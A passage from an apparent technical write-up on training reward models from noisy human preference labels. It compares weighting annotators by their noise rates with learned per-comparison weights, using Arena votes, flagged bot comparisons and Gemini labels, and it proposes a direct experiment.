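| Individual noise rates, weights shuffled among annotators | 213 to 1,850 |
| C dropped, A and B corrected and weighted | 2,880 |

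For the shuffled run, the trainer keeps each annotator's correct ρ in the loss but gives their weight to another annotator. If the shuffled weights do as well as the real ones, the improvement didn't come from knowing who was reliable. A large pool allows many shuffles, so the trainer should run several, swapping weights between annotators with similar numbers of labels.

Dropping the worst annotators is the simplest alternative, and the table suggests that it gives nearly all the benefit of weighting when one source is close to random. Testing it requires a control that drops the same number of labels at random. Driss and colleagues included such controls in their data selection experiments. They also repeated the remaining comparisons until each run had the same number of training steps, so that a smaller dataset didn't also mean less training.

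Measuring accuracy separately for each group of annotators can reveal losses that are not visible in the average. If accuracy rises by two points for 80% of annotators and falls by five for the rest, the average still improves by 0.6 points. Each group's score must be adjusted for that group's noise rate, ρ. An observed accuracy of 82% for a group with ρ = 0.10 and an observed accuracy of 70% for a group with ρ = 0.25 both correspond to a true accuracy of 90%.

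### Learned weights

Driss and colleagues offer the main alternative to noise-rate weighting. Their method adjusts the weight of every training comparison to lower the reward model's loss on a small set of trusted comparisons that represent the intended use. It doesn't need noise rates or annotator identifiers.

This method sets the weights by training the reward model for part of a run, measuring its loss on the trusted set, and working backwards through the training steps to calculate how a small change in each weight would have changed that loss. It then adjusts the weights, continues training, and repeats the whole run several times. The reward model still trains on the ordinary loss.

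The main training pool had 155,577 votes from Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a site where the public compares chatbots. The trusted set had 6,796 comparisons in science, mathematics and coding, labelled by qualified people or checked against correct answers, and another 6,796 served as the test set. Learned weights gave a lower test loss (0.578) than the best method that selected a subset of the votes (0.619).

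Much of the benefit probably came from matching the subject matter. In a related run, equal weights gave a test loss of 0.663, hardly better than the 0.693 of a model that has learned nothing, and learned weights lowered it to 0.557. Arena votes cover all kinds of requests, and Arena voters may value different things from a mathematics checker. Weighting annotators by their noise rates would not correct either difference.

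The experiments with bots come closer to testing label noise. Driss and colleagues added 10,000 comparisons that Arena had flagged as bot or adversarial activity to between 10,000 and 100,000 human ones. The added comparisons harmed ordinary training most when they made up a large share of the pool. Learned weights restored performance in almost all cases, and the bots' weights fell as the method ran.

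Another experiment combined 45,000 human votes with 110,000 labels from Gemini 3 Flash, which agreed with human voters 68% of the time. Training on the combination with equal weights gave a worse reward model than training on the human votes alone, but training on it with learned weights gave the best one. Using a single noise rate for Gemini could lower the influence of all its labels, but couldn't separate the useful ones from the rest.

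Learned weights can overfit the trusted set. When the target was a set of 3,000 expert-level Arena prompts, the first few adjustments to the weights for the full pool improved the test loss, but later ones made it worse. The method also takes a lot of compute. On a pool of 77,000 comparisons, it took 58 GPU-hours to reach a science test loss of 0.635 with a model of only half a billion parameters. The weights need not be relearned for every model, since those learned with the small model also helped larger ones. A version that predicts weights from the text of a comparison also worked on new data.

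### How to spend trusted comparisons

For a stable team whose errors are mostly careless slips, a few hundred trusted comparisons are better used as gold questions than as the target for learned weights. If 40 annotators each label 2,500 comparisons, giving each annotator 50 gold questions adds only 2% to the work. The resulting noise rates are easy to interpret, and the project can use them to correct the scale of the rewards and to decide whom to train or rehire.

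Learned weights suit anonymous voters, large crowds whose members label 20 or 30 comparisons each, and pools where quality depends on the subject or the source rather than the annotator. They can also reduce a shared bias, such as a preference for long answers, if the trusted set is free of it. They are riskier when annotators legitimately disagree, because they give more influence to labels that match the tastes in the trusted set.

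A project with several thousand trusted comparisons can use some for ordinary training and others as the target for learned weights. Driss and colleagues tested different splits of the science comparisons, and at every budget they tried, the best result came from using 250 as the target and training on the rest. The project could instead use some of the remainder as gold questions, as long as it sets aside a separate test set.

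### The missing experiment

Several studies come close to testing the weights n(1 − 2ρ)². Cao et al. and Huang et al. didn't train a reward model, Wang et al. used one noise rate for all annotators, and Ghafouri et al. didn't test the reliability weights they proposed.

Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model with a separate trust value for each annotator on simulated robot-control tasks in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*. Each trust value works like the sensitivity β, except that it can become negative for an annotator who consistently chooses the worse option. As long as reliable annotators outnumbered adversarial ones, the method learned good behaviour in tests where equal weighting failed. Adversarial annotators make this setting much harsher than an ordinary preference pool, and the method estimates trust values from the preference labels rather than from measured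 noise rates and sample sizes.

A direct test could start with simulated annotators. An existing reward model would supply the true rewards, and the experimenters would draw clean labels from them with the Bradley-Terry model. They would flip labels at known rates to create two pools, one like A, B and C and one with rates from 0.05 to 0.35, and do every run in the table with several random seeds. They would also train on 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 clean labels, and on larger clean sets for the second pool. Plotting accuracy against the number of clean labels would show how many clean labels give the same accuracy as each noisy run, and so whether the weighted A, B and C pool matches about 3,000.

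The next stage could use 40 real annotators, who would each answer 50 gold questions and label a few thousand comparisons, while experts supply at least 2,000 test labels. The experimenters would repeat the same runs and add one that learns a single weight per annotator, using an adaptation of Driss and colleagues' method with the corrected loss instead of the ordinary one. Learning only 40 weights should make overfitting less of a problem. If the annotators differ mainly in how often they make accidental errors, the learned weight per label should be roughly proportional to (1 − 2ρ)². The experimenters would look more closely at any annotator with a low measured noise rate and a low learned weight, since the cause could be a shared bias, hard comparisons or different preferences.
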